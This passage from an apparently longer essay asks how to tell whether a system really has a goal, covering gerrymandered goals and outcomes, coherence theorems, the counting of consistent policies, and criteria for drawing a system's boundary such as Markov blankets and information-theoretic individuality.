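The same thing happens with goals. If a robot spends December putting green blocks in a bin, its behaviour fits both the goal of collecting green blocks and the goal of collecting grue ones. In January we can show it some new blocks and see which it picks. If it still picks green, it wasn't collecting grue blocks, but someone can define a new word with a later date, so waiting can rule out any particular goal of this kind but never all of them.

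### Maurice's holidays

Grue merges things that differ. Someone can also rescue a description by splitting one outcome into several.

The best-known discussion comes from a dispute about David Hume's view that no preference is irrational in itself, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes extreme Humeans, who hold only this view, from moderate Humeans, who add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as circular ones. Broome thinks the moderate position collapses into the extreme one.

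His example is Maurice, who stays at home when the alternative is Rome, goes to Rome when the alternative is mountaineering, and goes mountaineering when the alternative is staying at home. No ranking of the three holidays fits these choices. Maurice protests that there are really four outcomes, because staying at home makes him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, writes out the ranking that results, from best to worst:

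1. home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having turned down mountaineering

All three choices are now consistent. Maurice has a decent excuse, but the method would work without it. We can always label an outcome with whatever the person turned down, so we can redescribe any circle of choices between pairs as non-circular. Broome calls this the emptiness problem, because a ban on circular preferences is empty if nobody can violate it.

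Broome offers two possible rules for distinguishing outcomes. We could count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could let any difference make two outcomes distinct, but require people to be indifferent between them unless the difference makes a preference rational. Broome argues that a moderate Humean can't accept either rule, because each forbids certain preferences as unreasonable in themselves. Mamou replies that using decision theory means assuming somebody has already described the outcomes in a way that captures what matters to the agent. Decision theory provides no way to judge whether that description is legitimate, so this needs a separate theory.

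Broome's rules are hard to apply outside human affairs. I doubt anyone could say what it is rational for a moth or a language model to prefer. A more usable rule is to accept a split if the difference it relies on also affects choices that the split wasn't introduced to explain. Mamou retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest picks one of two desserts and his host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but when the choice is between the two apples he politely takes the small one. If politeness explains the circle, he should take the big apple once the host has eaten. A split between "small apple" and "small apple when the other one was big" that was made only to break the circle gives us no reason to expect this.

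James Dreier suggested also asking Maurice whether he would prefer "staying at home when Rome was on offer" to mountaineering. Nobody could give him that choice, but his answer would show whether he cares about the circumstances in the way he claims. Mamou objects that the special circumstance may belong to a different outcome. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but because Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. Her explanation is as good as his, but it requires splitting the outcome "Rome", so it implies nothing about how she ranks home against mountaineering. Dreier's question is also only useful to an observer if the thing being studied can answer it.

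Choices between gambles raise the same problem. Suppose somebody draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the gambles pay as follows:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

People tend to choose gamble 2 over gamble 1, but gamble 3 over gamble 4. This violates expected utility theory, because the two pairs differ only in what tickets 35–100 pay, and within each pair those tickets pay the same in both gambles. A common defence is that winning nothing is worse for someone who turned down a certain $2,400, because they would regret it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that this makes the choices consistent, but raises the worry that the same defence could excuse any violation.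 Here too, we can test the explanation by its further consequences. If regret is the reason, announcing the ticket number afterwards should make gamble 3 less attractive, since anyone who drew ticket 1 would learn that gamble 4 would have paid.

The encyclopedia describes two responses to the general worry that the theory fits everybody. One is to restrict which outcomes people may distinguish. The other is to accept that the theory fits everybody and use it to organise what we know about a person's beliefs and desires. The second response may suit an economist who already knows that her subjects want things, but it doesn't help someone find out whether a system wants anything.

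### Lewis on natural groupings

The philosopher David Lewis thought that some ways of grouping things are objectively better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains that, for Lewis, every set of actual and possible objects has a corresponding property, that of belonging to the set, so even an arbitrary grouping has one. A small number of properties are *natural*, meaning roughly that the things that share them really are alike. Being electrically charged is a good candidate for a natural property, while being electrically charged and not part of a fish is a poor one.

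In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) argues that simplicity can't replace this distinction. For any theory S, however complicated, we can invent a predicate F that applies to everything in worlds where S is true and to nothing in any other world. The theory then becomes "everything is F", which is about as short as a theory can get. Lewis's remedy is to compare theories only after writing each one in a vocabulary that refers to natural properties. With the same rule for goals, nobody could shorten "do whatever the rock did" by inventing a single word for it.

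Lewis also argues that behaviour can't settle what somebody wants, even if we know everything they would do. Suppose a woman gives money to a distant village she will never visit. In world 1 the money buys food, and in world 2 it buys poison, but she sees the same receipts and does the same things in both. The natural interpretation is that she thinks world 1 is 99% likely and values it at 10, and thinks world 2 is 1% likely and values it at −10. The expected value of giving is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8. If we swap the probabilities and values between the two worlds, she is 99% sure the money buys poison and values that at 10. The expected value is still 9.8, and all her choices stay the same. Lewis proves that the swapped interpretation always fits the subject's behaviour as well as the original, provided the two worlds are alike in the subject's evidence and behaviour.

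We don't take such interpretations seriously, and Lewis thinks we are right not to. When we interpret somebody, we presume that they have reasonable beliefs and desires with fairly natural contents. We assume that people want a long life, not that they want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks.

Evidence can override the presumption. Lewis discusses "quaddition", an operation that matches addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever one of the numbers is above some limit. If a pupil has only done small sums, her answers fit both adding and quadding. We should say that she is adding, because quadding is "worse by a disjunction". But if she announced that she had decided to quadd for fun, and then wrote 5 under every big sum, we would have to believe her. I think anyone who proposes a strange goal should likewise have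 to point to behaviour that the ordinary goal doesn't explain.

Naturalness in Lewis's sense is less helpful for ranking the goals people discuss. Physics is his guide to which properties are natural, and by that standard a cappuccino is a gerrymandered object. The encyclopedia entry on natural properties gives "being a cappuccino" as an unnatural property, in contrast to "being composed entirely of carbon dioxide molecules", yet wanting a cappuccino is a very ordinary goal. Checkmate and market share are also unnatural by this standard. Some philosophers also want to avoid Lewis's metaphysics. Eddon and Meacham (2015), in *No Work For a Theory of Universals*, try to rebuild his accounts of laws, reference and other matters without perfectly natural properties. A judge doesn't have to take sides, because the simpler rule of sticking to words that people already used is enough, and it allows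 "cappuccino".

### When only the final state counts

Some restrictions are precise enough for us to calculate what they exclude. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), by the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell, studies one of these. In its model, the world is in one of several states at each moment. The system chooses an action, which may depend on the state and the time, and the state and action together determine the next state. The process ends after a fixed number of steps. Each possible final state s has a value v(s), and nothing that happens earlier has any value.

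If every final state has the same value, then every policy is optimal. Wentworth and Lorell exclude this *uniform* case and prove that some policies are not optimal for any other values. A system that follows one of these policies is not serving any goal about the final state.

The simplest example is a system that always stays where it is, in a world where it could move from any state to any other. It stays in A when it could have gone to B, so if its policy is optimal, A must be worth at least as much as B. By the same reasoning, B must be worth at least as much as A, so the two are equal. This holds for every pair of states, so all states must have the same value.

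The general proof works backwards from the end. Let V(s, t) be the best final value that the system can still reach from state s at time t. At the final time, V(s, t) is v(s). At any earlier time, it is the largest V(s′, t+1) among the states s′ that the system can reach in one step. An optimal policy always moves to a state s′ with this largest value.

Suppose the policy goes to x from one state and to y from another, both at time t, although x and y were available from each. If the policy is optimal, x and y must have equal V. An optimal policy reaches the best final value still available, so the final states it reaches from x and y must also have equal value. Each such pair of conflicting choices therefore forces two final states to have equal value, and a cycle of preferences does the same for everything in it. If these equalities link all the final states, the policy can be optimal only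 if they all have the same value.

If the ties don't link all the final states, we can group together the states that must have equal value. Any preferences between groups never form a cycle, so we can number the groups from worst to best and use those numbers as values. So a policy fails exactly when its contradictions link all the final states.

None of this requires money, a trader who exploits the system, or a perfect system. If a policy always gets within ε of the best available value but makes contradictory choices between A and B, then their values differ by at most ε. For example, a cat that stays on whichever cushion it is already on may prefer the red one slightly, but not by more than the effort of getting up.

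The test needs real alternatives. If the doors between three rooms are locked, staying put is optimal whatever the system values, so we learn nothing from it. The test also needs a system that knows what state it is in. Wentworth and Lorell warn that uncertainty about the state "completely destroys the proof", because a system may then act to gain or store information. A rat might run down one arm of a maze, come back and try the other. If we look only at its position, it seems to be undoing its own work, but it may have been finding out where the food was.

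### Counting the policies that pass

Suppose a system makes a single move among three states, A, B and C, and can go from any state to any state. A policy specifies where to go from each state, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 policies. Since every state is reachable, an optimal policy always moves to a state with the highest value.

- Three policies always choose the same state, such as "go to A from everywhere". They fit a goal on which that state is strictly the best.
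- Eighteen policies use exactly two of the states. There are three ways to pick the two, and for each there are 2³ − 2 = 6 policies that use both. They fit a goal on which those two states tie for best and the third is worse.
- Six policies use all three states, each once. One of them stays put, three swap two states and leave the other alone, and two go round in a circle. All the states must then be equally good, so these six fail.

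Of the 27 policies, 21 pass if we allow ties for best, and only 3 pass if one state must be strictly best. Adding a move beforehand wouldn't change these proportions, because a system that can reach any state on its last move can still reach the best one whatever it did earlier. There would be 27 × 27 = 729 policies, and 27 × 21 = 567 would pass with ties.

The gap grows quickly with the number of states:

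| States | Policies | Pass if ties are allowed | Pass if one state must be strictly best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 (50%) | 2 (50%) |
| 3 | 27 | 21 (78%) | 3 (11%) |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3,005 (96%) | 5 (0.16%) |
| 10 | 10 billion | all but 3,628,800 (99.96%) | 10 (one in a billion) |

With ten states and ties allowed, the test has almost no power. A random policy leaves three or four states unused on average, and we could then say that its goal was to avoid them. If we require a single best state, a random policy almost never passes.

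*Coherence of Caches and Agents*, a companion essay to the toy theorem, describes two ways to treat ties, and both have problems. On the strict reading, a system that is indifferent between two options should choose between them at random, so if it always makes the same choice from a given state, we can infer that it isn't indifferent. This rule excludes some sensible goals, such as that of a pedestrian who wants to stay out of the road but doesn't care where else they are. On the lenient reading, the system only has to avoid picking a worse option over a better one, and nearly everything meets that standard.

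There are two practical solutions. The first is to name the good outcomes before watching the system. If we name five of the ten states in advance, a random policy lands in them from all ten starting points only once in 1,024 tries, so the test is powerful even though it allows a five-way tie. If we name nine, this happens 35% of the time, so the set mustn't be too big. The second is to test whether a supposed tie is real by adding a small bonus to one side. If A and B are equally good, a small bonus at A should be enough to move the system from B to A.

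Artificial groupings let more of the 27 policies pass. If we treat any two states as a single outcome whenever a policy uses both, the eighteen policies in the middle group pass even the strict test, because "A or B" is now one outcome and is strictly the best. "Glorp" worked the same way for the dog. If we instead split each final state by where the system started, so that "A, having started in B" differs from "A, having started in C", all 27 policies pass the strict test, because no outcome is available from two different starting points and so no contradiction is possible. Maurice's defence would do the same if we allowed it without limit.

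### Rewards at every step

The toy theorem depends on giving no value to anything before the end. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if we can also choose rewards for earlier steps, every policy passes again, because we can reward each of its moves so heavily that nothing later could outweigh it.

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* explains more about what is lost. A *cache* is a table in which a program stores results so that it doesn't have to work them out again. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the previous two, so if a program's cache of Fibonacci numbers contains 3, 5 and 11 in a row, we can tell from those three entries alone that something has gone wrong.

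A system that plans ahead can store values in the same way. In the essay's example, a player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it, and only the final number scores. From 23, the four possible operations lead to 23, 25, 22 or 70. The value of holding 23 on one turn should therefore equal the highest of the values of holding 23, 25, 22 or 70 on the next turn. This is the *Bellman condition*, the rule we used above to work backwards from the end. If the stored values for the next turn are 10, 12, 9 and 31, the stored value of 23 now should be 31, and an entry of 40 would be a mistake.

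We can check this condition without knowing which final numbers score well, because it depends only on which moves are possible. That would be very useful for examining an artificial system whose stored values we can read. However, the essay goes slightly too far in claiming that a system whose values violate the condition can't be maximising anything about the final state. If we doubled only the values for turn six, the condition would fail, but the options on each turn would keep the same ranking, so the system would make the same choices. A violation is therefore a reason to look at the choices themselves.

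Once each step can have its own reward, any set of values can satisfy the Bellman condition. Suppose a system assigns 7 to its present state and 2 to the state that follows its next move. The condition holds if the move itself earns a reward of 5, since 5 + 2 = 7. In general, the reward for moving from s to s′ is V(s, t) − V(s′, t+1). (The essay's author gives this formula in the comments with the sign reversed.) Strictly, these rewards make all the available moves equally good, so to single out one policy we would also subtract a point for every move that policy doesn't make.

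Wentworth and Lorell conclude that consistency is informative when a system acts now for the sake of something far in the future. They compare this to electric fields. Any electric field could come from some arrangement of charges, but only certain fields are possible in a region without charges. Similarly, we can test for a goal by looking at choices some distance away from what the goal is about. Formal measures of goal-directedness often do something similar by leaving the system's actions out of the things it may value.

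### Goals about conduct and about the present

A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* objected that the essay seemed to leave only two possibilities, a system that pursues a distant goal and an object like a rock. His example was Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with honour and integrity in the meantime. He added that people care whether things are pleasant or unpleasant right now. Bob obviously has goals, so a definition that excludes him is too narrow.

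The final-state test handles some purposeful behaviour badly. A night watchman who walks from A to B to C and back to A follows one of the six failing policies, so the test puts him in the same class as a system that never moves. Yet he walks in a circle so that no room goes unchecked for long, and that goal isn't about where he is when his shift ends.

Economists and philosophers have long accepted goals of this sort. Sen (1997) argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that preferences can depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it. The encyclopedia's decision theory entry makes a similar point about ethics. If someone objects to lying, we can record in each outcome whether they lied to bring it about, and distinguish their own lies from other people's.

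This allows a goal to be about conduct without allowing it to be about everything. Suppose Bob chooses to stay in debt when he could clear it by stealing, but later clears it honestly when he gets the chance. If the only outcomes are "in debt" and "out of debt", his choices contradict each other. If we also include whether he stole, there are three outcomes, and his choices fit the ranking "out of debt honestly, in debt honestly, out of debt by theft".

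The addition does make the test weaker. Bob's two choices cover only two of the three pairs of outcomes, so they would have fitted some ranking whatever he chose. If he also has to choose between clearing the debt honestly and clearing it by theft, there are 2³ = 8 possible patterns of choice. Six of them fit some strict ranking, so someone who tossed a coin each time would still pass 75% of the time. But the test soon gets harder to pass by chance as we ask about more of a fixed list. Five outcomes form ten pairs and 1,024 patterns, of which only 120, or 12%, fit a ranking. A description that mentions conduct can therefore gain support if the list stays fixed as we observe more choices. It gains more if "stole" also covers padding an expenses claim and Bob turns out to avoid that too.

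We should be careful about describing such goals as absolute. Someone may say that he would never kill an innocent person, whatever was at stake. If that rule takes priority over everything else, he should never drive to the shops, because each trip carries a tiny chance of killing someone. The encyclopedia treats this as a difficulty for fitting strict prohibitions into decision theory. Someone judging a system therefore can't tell from its behaviour in clear cases how it will behave when it only risks breaking its rule.

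A goal about the present can also look like an inconsistency. In a reply to the LessWrong post about utility maximisers, the man who defended his changing choices of fruit also asked whether the furniture shop had exploited him by selling him a bed for when he wants to sleep and chairs for when he wants to be awake. It hadn't, and he regretted neither purchase. His preference reverses twice a day if we list the outcomes as "in bed" and "in a chair", but stays the same if we include whether he is tired. Adding tiredness is legitimate because we can detect it in other ways and use it to predict, for example, that he'll sleep by day after a night shift. "He prefers beds between eleven and seven" would fit his ordinary week just as well but would give the wrong prediction after a night shift.

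Sometimes an apparent reversal doesn't require adding anything to what the goal is about. Sen points out that people may have to choose before they have made up their minds. A woman with two job offers and a Friday deadline will pick one of them, and might have picked the other on Thursday. A judge who explained the difference by treating the same job as a different outcome on each day would be inventing a goal when the woman was just undecided.

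### Signs of an artificial grouping of outcomes

Some warning signs are visible in the description itself, and others only appear when we vary the circumstances.

- **No outcome ever comes up twice.** The description mentions the action taken, the starting point or the options refused, so the system never gets a chance to contradict itself. Ask which two choices, taken together, would have counted against the goal.
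- **The split sits exactly where the trouble was.** Maurice's two ways of staying at home are suspicious if looking cowardly matters to him nowhere else in his life.
- **The system couldn't tell the difference.** If a robot has no clock and no other way to find out the date, a goal that changes on New Year's Eve can't be guiding it.
- **The best group is very large, or somebody drew it after watching.** "Anywhere but state 7" is a fair goal if we named state 7 beforehand, and nearly worthless if we noticed afterwards that the system hadn't gone there.
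- **An exception names a particular date, place or individual, and nobody can say why that one.** A delivery robot that avoids one street may have a reason, such as a steep kerb. If so, it should avoid other steep kerbs, and it should use the street again once someone fits a ramp.

A group of things that looks odd to people can still be what a system's goal is about. Many flowers have ultraviolet markings that bees can see and people can't. An observer who listed the flowers a bee visited by their human-visible colours might find yellows and whites with nothing in common. An ultraviolet photograph could show the marking they share, and the observer could then paint it on a paper disc to test whether the bee comes to it.

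## Deciding which parts of the world count as the system

A thermostat contains a temperature sensor and a switch, but it can't heat anything by itself. When we say that it keeps the house at 20 degrees, the system we have in mind probably includes the boiler and the wiring. It might also include the walls, since the boiler couldn't hold 20 degrees in an open field. Anyone who says that a system has a goal has to draw a *system boundary*, the line between the system and its surroundings. A badly drawn boundary can make an object look like part of a goal-directed system when it isn't, or hide a goal that is there.

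### Artificial unions and bad cuts

Suppose someone treats a thermostat in Oslo and a rock in Lima as a single system. The pair keeps a room in Oslo at 20 degrees and turns the boiler back on when somebody opens a window, so it passes nearly every test for having goals that the thermostat passes. We can show that the rock doesn't belong in the system by splitting the pair, because the thermostat works just as well alone and the rock's behavior doesn't change.

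A heart together with a fifth of the lungs is also a bad grouping, but splitting it doesn't show why, because the two parts depend on each other. The heart pumps blood through that piece of lung, and the blood picks up oxygen there. The grouping is bad because it leaves out the rest of the lungs. The included piece fills and empties in time with the rest, so describing it separately means describing the breathing rhythm twice. To find this fault, we have to move the boundary to include the rest of the lungs, which lets us describe the rhythm only once.

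Both checks compare one boundary with others nearby, so they need a standard for saying which boundary is better.

### A membrane that keeps useful things in

Udell draws an agent's boundary where its reflexes jointly keep resources in, a standard that comes from biology. A bird turns seeds into body tissue and gets rid of heat and waste, so its skin separates order inside from disorder outside, regardless of who observes it. Udell also mentions a theory that life began in bubbles in porous rock, where some ions stayed in and others stayed out. One pump running backwards could drain what the others had gathered, much as clashing reflexes leave an animal hungry.

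Drawing the system's boundary at a barrier that holds useful things inside works well for a cell or a cat. It also excludes the thermorock, because no such barrier surrounds its parts in Oslo and Lima. But a squirrel buries much of its food outside its skin, and a heart does its job by sending blood away. A steel safe also meets the criterion, since it keeps money inside, yet it isn't well described as having goals.

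Research on *cellular automata*, which are grids of cells that all update by a fixed rule, suggests a way to exclude the safe: require that a system's boundary repair itself after damage. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) asks when a region of such a grid counts as an individual. If a membrane is only a pattern in the cells, a random disturbance will usually open it. If the rule makes the membrane indestructible and inert, the inside is disconnected from the outside, and a map of which cells affect which is enough to show this. A membrane that reforms after damage is more interesting, but Doubrovinski lists constructing a rule that produces one as an open problem. The cat has a boundary of this kind because its skin heals after a cut, whereas a hole drilled in the safe stays open.

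### Markov blankets

Another proposal replaces the physical boundary with a statistical one. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with a burglar alarm that goes off when it detects movement. A burglar or a neighbour's cat might cause the movement, and a power surge can set off the alarm without any movement. Once we know that something moved, learning that it was the cat doesn't change our estimate of whether the alarm went off, so the cat and the alarm are *conditionally independent* given the movement. In symbols, x₁ and x₂ are conditionally independent given x₃ if p(x₁, x₂ | x₃) = p(x₁ | x₃) × p(x₂ | x₃).

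The *Markov blanket* of a variable is the smallest set of other variables whose values, once known, make all the rest irrelevant to predicting it. In a network of causes, it consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988, and researchers use blankets to simplify calculations by ignoring the variables outside them. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have since used blankets to mark where an organism ends. In their account, "sensory" states carry influences in and "active" states carry them out.

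The alarm example shows why having a blanket is weak evidence that something is an agent. The blanket of the movement consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge belongs because, once we know the alarm went off, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely. This blanket is mathematically correct, but nobody thinks a movement in the hall is an agent with those four things as its boundary. The thermorock also has a blanket, which we get by combining the thermostat's and the rock's.

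In his best-known demonstration, from 2013, Friston simulated particles drifting in a fluid until they formed a blob. He labelled the eight most densely connected particles "internal" and computed their blanket, which surrounded them like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the particles affected only their near neighbours. They also object that somebody has to choose the inside before the method can be applied. Choosing a different variable as the inside gives a different blanket.

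Even with a sensible inside, the blanket can include the wrong things. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, neurons in the spine fire and the leg kicks. The patient's brain can also make these neurons fire. If we take the brain's command as the inside, the firing is one of its effects and the hammer blow is another cause of the firing, so the doctor's hammer becomes part of the patient's boundary. Choosing the spinal neurons as the inside doesn't help, because somebody else could also move the leg by kicking it. The boundary also depends on how much detail the modeller includes, since the hammer acts on a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine.

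Bruineberg and colleagues therefore separate "Pearl blankets", which are features of a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be boundaries in the world and need assumptions that the mathematics doesn't supply. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction but think it is too sharp, and propose a continuum between the two. The continuum may correctly describe how scientists use blankets, but blankets are equally easy to find at every point on it.

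### How well a system predicts its own future

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, imagine visitors to another planet who want to pick out its individuals without knowing what life there looks like. They suggest looking for groupings whose present state says a lot about their own next state. To measure this they use *mutual information*, written I(X; Y), which is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces our uncertainty about Y. Let Sₙ be the state of the proposed system at step n, and Eₙ the state of its environment. Three quantities matter:

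- A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ) is what the system's present tells us about its own next state.
- A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ) is what the system's present adds if we already know the environment.
- nC = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ) is what the environment adds if we already know the system.

In a 2014 version of the paper, Krakauer and colleagues take a high nC as a sign that we have chosen the wrong unit, because most of the explanation lies outside it. They propose finding the boundary by adding parts until prediction stops improving. Adding an animal's metabolism should help us predict what the animal does, but adding a second animal's limbs probably won't.

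However, neither A* nor A ever falls when we add parts. A thermostat whose heater alternates between on and off at each step has an A* of 1 bit, because its present state always predicts its next one. Two such thermostats in different cities have an A* of 2 bits, so the artificial union scores higher than either thermostat alone. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper that a precise boundary requires some penalty for size, but they don't say what it should be.

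In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) divide a group's A* by its number of members. At each of several mutation rates, they ran 10,000 simulations of an ecosystem in which how well each species reproduces depends on which others are present. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher per member than single species. Just below the rate at which stable populations became impossible, single species scored highest. When every species affected every other with equal strength, no groups larger than two emerged.

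The members of a high-scoring group can still want different things. The highest-scoring groups of six included pronounced predator–prey relationships. A fox and a rabbit can form a very predictable pair because the fox is trying to eat the rabbit.

### Describing the parts together

A simpler test captures much of the same idea. We describe the behaviour of two parts separately, then together, and count how many bits the joint description saves.

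Treating the thermorock as one system saves nothing, because knowing what the rock did in Lima doesn't shorten the record of the boiler in Oslo. Two ants carrying a dead beetle can be recorded more briefly together. Each second an ant moves in one of four directions, which takes 2 bits to record, so two separate records take 4 bits a second. If the second ant always moves in the same direction as the first, 2 bits are enough for both. If it does so 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three directions at random, the pair takes about 2.63 bits a second on average. That saves 1.37 bits a second, or 82 bits a minute, which soon exceeds the number of bits needed to state the rule.

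The table compares this test with three versions of Krakauer's measure. "Pair minus parts" is the A* of the pair minus the A* of each member alone, a formula that Rajpal and colleagues also discuss. The thermostats and heaters alternate between on and off, and the leading ant picks a new random direction at every step. A thermostat alone has an A* of 1, and a rock or an ant alone has an A* of 0.

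| Pair | Bits saved per step, after the first | A* of the pair | A* per member | Pair minus parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat and rock | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two thermostats in different cities | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Two heaters on one timer | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Two ants moving together | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One ant repeating the other's last move | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A* gives the unconnected thermostats the same score as the leader and follower in the last row. We can tell them apart by dividing each score by the number of members and comparing the result with what a member scores alone. The thermostats and the ants both average 1 bit per member, but a thermostat alone also scores 1 bit, while an ant alone scores 0. Subtracting the members' individual scores from the group's score works too, but it gives the two heaters a negative score, because they share one bit of information and the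 formula subtracts it twice. The revised measure that Rajpal and colleagues prefer adds the overlap back and gives the heaters 0.

All the versions of A* miss the ants that move together, because they measure only how well one step predicts the next. The simple test detects these ants, but it also picks up coincidences with a shared cause. If two strangers put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain, describing them together saves bits, although neither is responding to the other. Most of that saving disappears if we already know about the rain. Krakauer's A makes a similar correction by assuming that we know the environment. When we don't know the shared cause, we can interfere with one member and watch the other. If we hold one ant still, its partner may stop or pull harder, but taking away one stranger's umbrella has no effect on the other's.

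### Putnam's rock

Interfering with a system can show things that no recording of it can. Doubrovinski proves that two systems can have identical histories, and even the same map of which cells influence which, and still contain different individuals. Two exact copies of an object have the same contents, so examining only the contents can't show that there are two. We can find out by disturbing one and seeing that the other carries on as before.

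Philosophers had a similar dispute about when a physical object carries out a computation. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary object implements every *finite automaton* that takes no input. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which, such as a traffic-light controller that cycles from red to green to amber.

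Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through six slightly different physical states in six minutes. We can define "red" as the rock's first or fourth state, "green" as its second or fifth, and "amber" as its third or sixth. Under these definitions, the rock goes through red, green and amber twice, as the controller would.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's scheme covers only what the rock happened to do, while a real implementation must also make the right transitions in circumstances that never arose. A real controller would go from green to amber whenever it was green. If a cloud had cooled the rock in the third minute, the rock might have entered a state to which Putnam's scheme assigns no colour.

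Chalmers then showed that even this requirement isn't enough. Suppose the rock contains something that works as a clock, which moves steadily through a series of states, and something that works as a dial, which stays wherever it is set. Someone can then assign a colour to every combination of clock reading and dial setting so that all the required transitions come out right, including those that never happen. Most interesting programs have states made up of several components, like the memory cells of a computer. Chalmers therefore added the condition that each component must correspond to its own part of the object, and that these parts must affect one another as the program requires. A rock is very unlikely to meet this condition for a complicated program.

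The same two steps apply to goals. Putnam's scheme resembles the trivial utility function that fits a system's actual history, and the clock and dial resemble the one that fits everything the system would do. So after asking what a system would do in other circumstances, we should also say which part does what and disturb the parts one at a time. In a heating system, the sensor detects the temperature, the switch compares it with the setting, and the boiler supplies the heat. If we warm the sensor with a hand, the boiler shuts off, whereas nothing we do to the rock in Lima changes anything in Oslo.

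Something can be necessary to a system without being part of it. A thermostat would stop working without the wall it hangs on, and a cat would stop hunting without oxygen. The thermostat's switch is part of the system because it responds to the temperature in a way that serves the goal, whereas the wall holds the thermostat up whatever the temperature. The house's outer walls are a harder case, since they help keep the heat in but don't respond to anything. We could reasonably count them as part of the system or as part of its surroundings, provided we make the same choice throughout the tests.

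### Ant colonies, firms and notebooks

An ant colony passes most of these tests. Foragers follow scent trails that other ants laid, so describing the ants together takes fewer bits than describing them separately, and if we wipe away part of a trail, the ants following it change course. Doubrovinski requires an individual to be connected, because otherwise a patchwork of pieces from separate copies would qualify, but defines connection by influence rather than distance, so the ants needn't be in one place.

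Krakauer and colleagues point out that colonies can be spread over several sites, and that in many species most of the workers don't reproduce. They also allow individuals to contain other individuals, so we can treat both the ant and the colony as systems, propose a goal for each, and test the goals separately. When a worker dies defending the nest, "the ant is trying to survive" predicts her behaviour badly, but "the colony is trying to survive" does much better.

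The edge of the colony is less clear. Some ants protect aphids and feed on the sugary liquid the aphids produce. Each species responds to the other, and describing them together takes fewer bits than describing them separately, yet the aphids may not do anything for the colony that they wouldn't do for themselves. The tests show how closely the two are connected, but they don't determine how close the connection must be for the aphids to count as part of the colony.

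When we treat a firm as a system, only some of what its employees do belongs to it. A sales manager's prices depend on what the factory can make, but her choice of dinner usually doesn't. If we include everything the employees do, we add a lot of behaviour that has nothing to do with the firm's goal, much as the thermorock includes a rock. If we include only the people on the payroll, we may leave out a supplier that makes parts for this firm alone and changes its schedule whenever the firm does.

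Two parts can be shorter to describe together without sharing a goal. When two rival firms are in a price war, each responds to the other's prices within hours. Describing them together therefore takes many fewer bits than describing them separately, and disturbing one certainly affects the other. But each firm would prefer the other to close. To show that two parts share a goal, we need evidence that one gives something up when doing so helps the other achieve that goal.

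*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) describes Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes addresses in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes there. If somebody secretly changes the address, he ends up on the wrong street. Describing Otto together with his notebook takes fewer bits, because "he goes to the address in his notebook" replaces a list of places.

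A tourist with a borrowed map would pass both tests too, and few people would call the map part of the tourist. Otto does more to maintain his notebook. He adds to it and would presumably replace it if he lost it, which is a little like a membrane healing. But a carpenter also looks after her tools, so maintenance alone doesn't settle the question. Markov blankets don't settle it either. *There is no “inference within a model”*, a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, argues that neither kind of blanket can show whether the mind extends beyond the body.

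We can partly decide what to count as the system by asking what we want to predict. If somebody swapped Otto's notebook for a stranger's, he would still want to see the museum, but he might not find it. So we can leave the notebook out when we say what he wants, and include it when we predict where he'll go. This stops working if he also writes his plans in the notebook and forgets them until he rereads them, because changing the notebook then changes what he tries to do. We face a similar uncertainty with a language model, since the system could be the model, the character it presents, or the model together with its tools.

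Some systems may not have a best boundary. For one simple cellular automaton, Doubrovinski proves that all regions of the same shape are equally self-contained. In such a case, anyone who reports that a region has a goal should also report what happens when they move the boundary. If the goal appears with only one boundary, and nothing else distinguishes that boundary from its neighbours, the goal probably comes from the choice of boundary.

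## Testing whether resources are used consistently

Suppose a courier firm pays an extra €40 to get one parcel across town an hour sooner, and the same afternoon refuses to pay €5 to do the same for a similar parcel. At €5 each, the firm could have sped up eight parcels for the €40 it spent on one. We can therefore see a problem without knowing how much the firm values speed, as long as it values speed at all.

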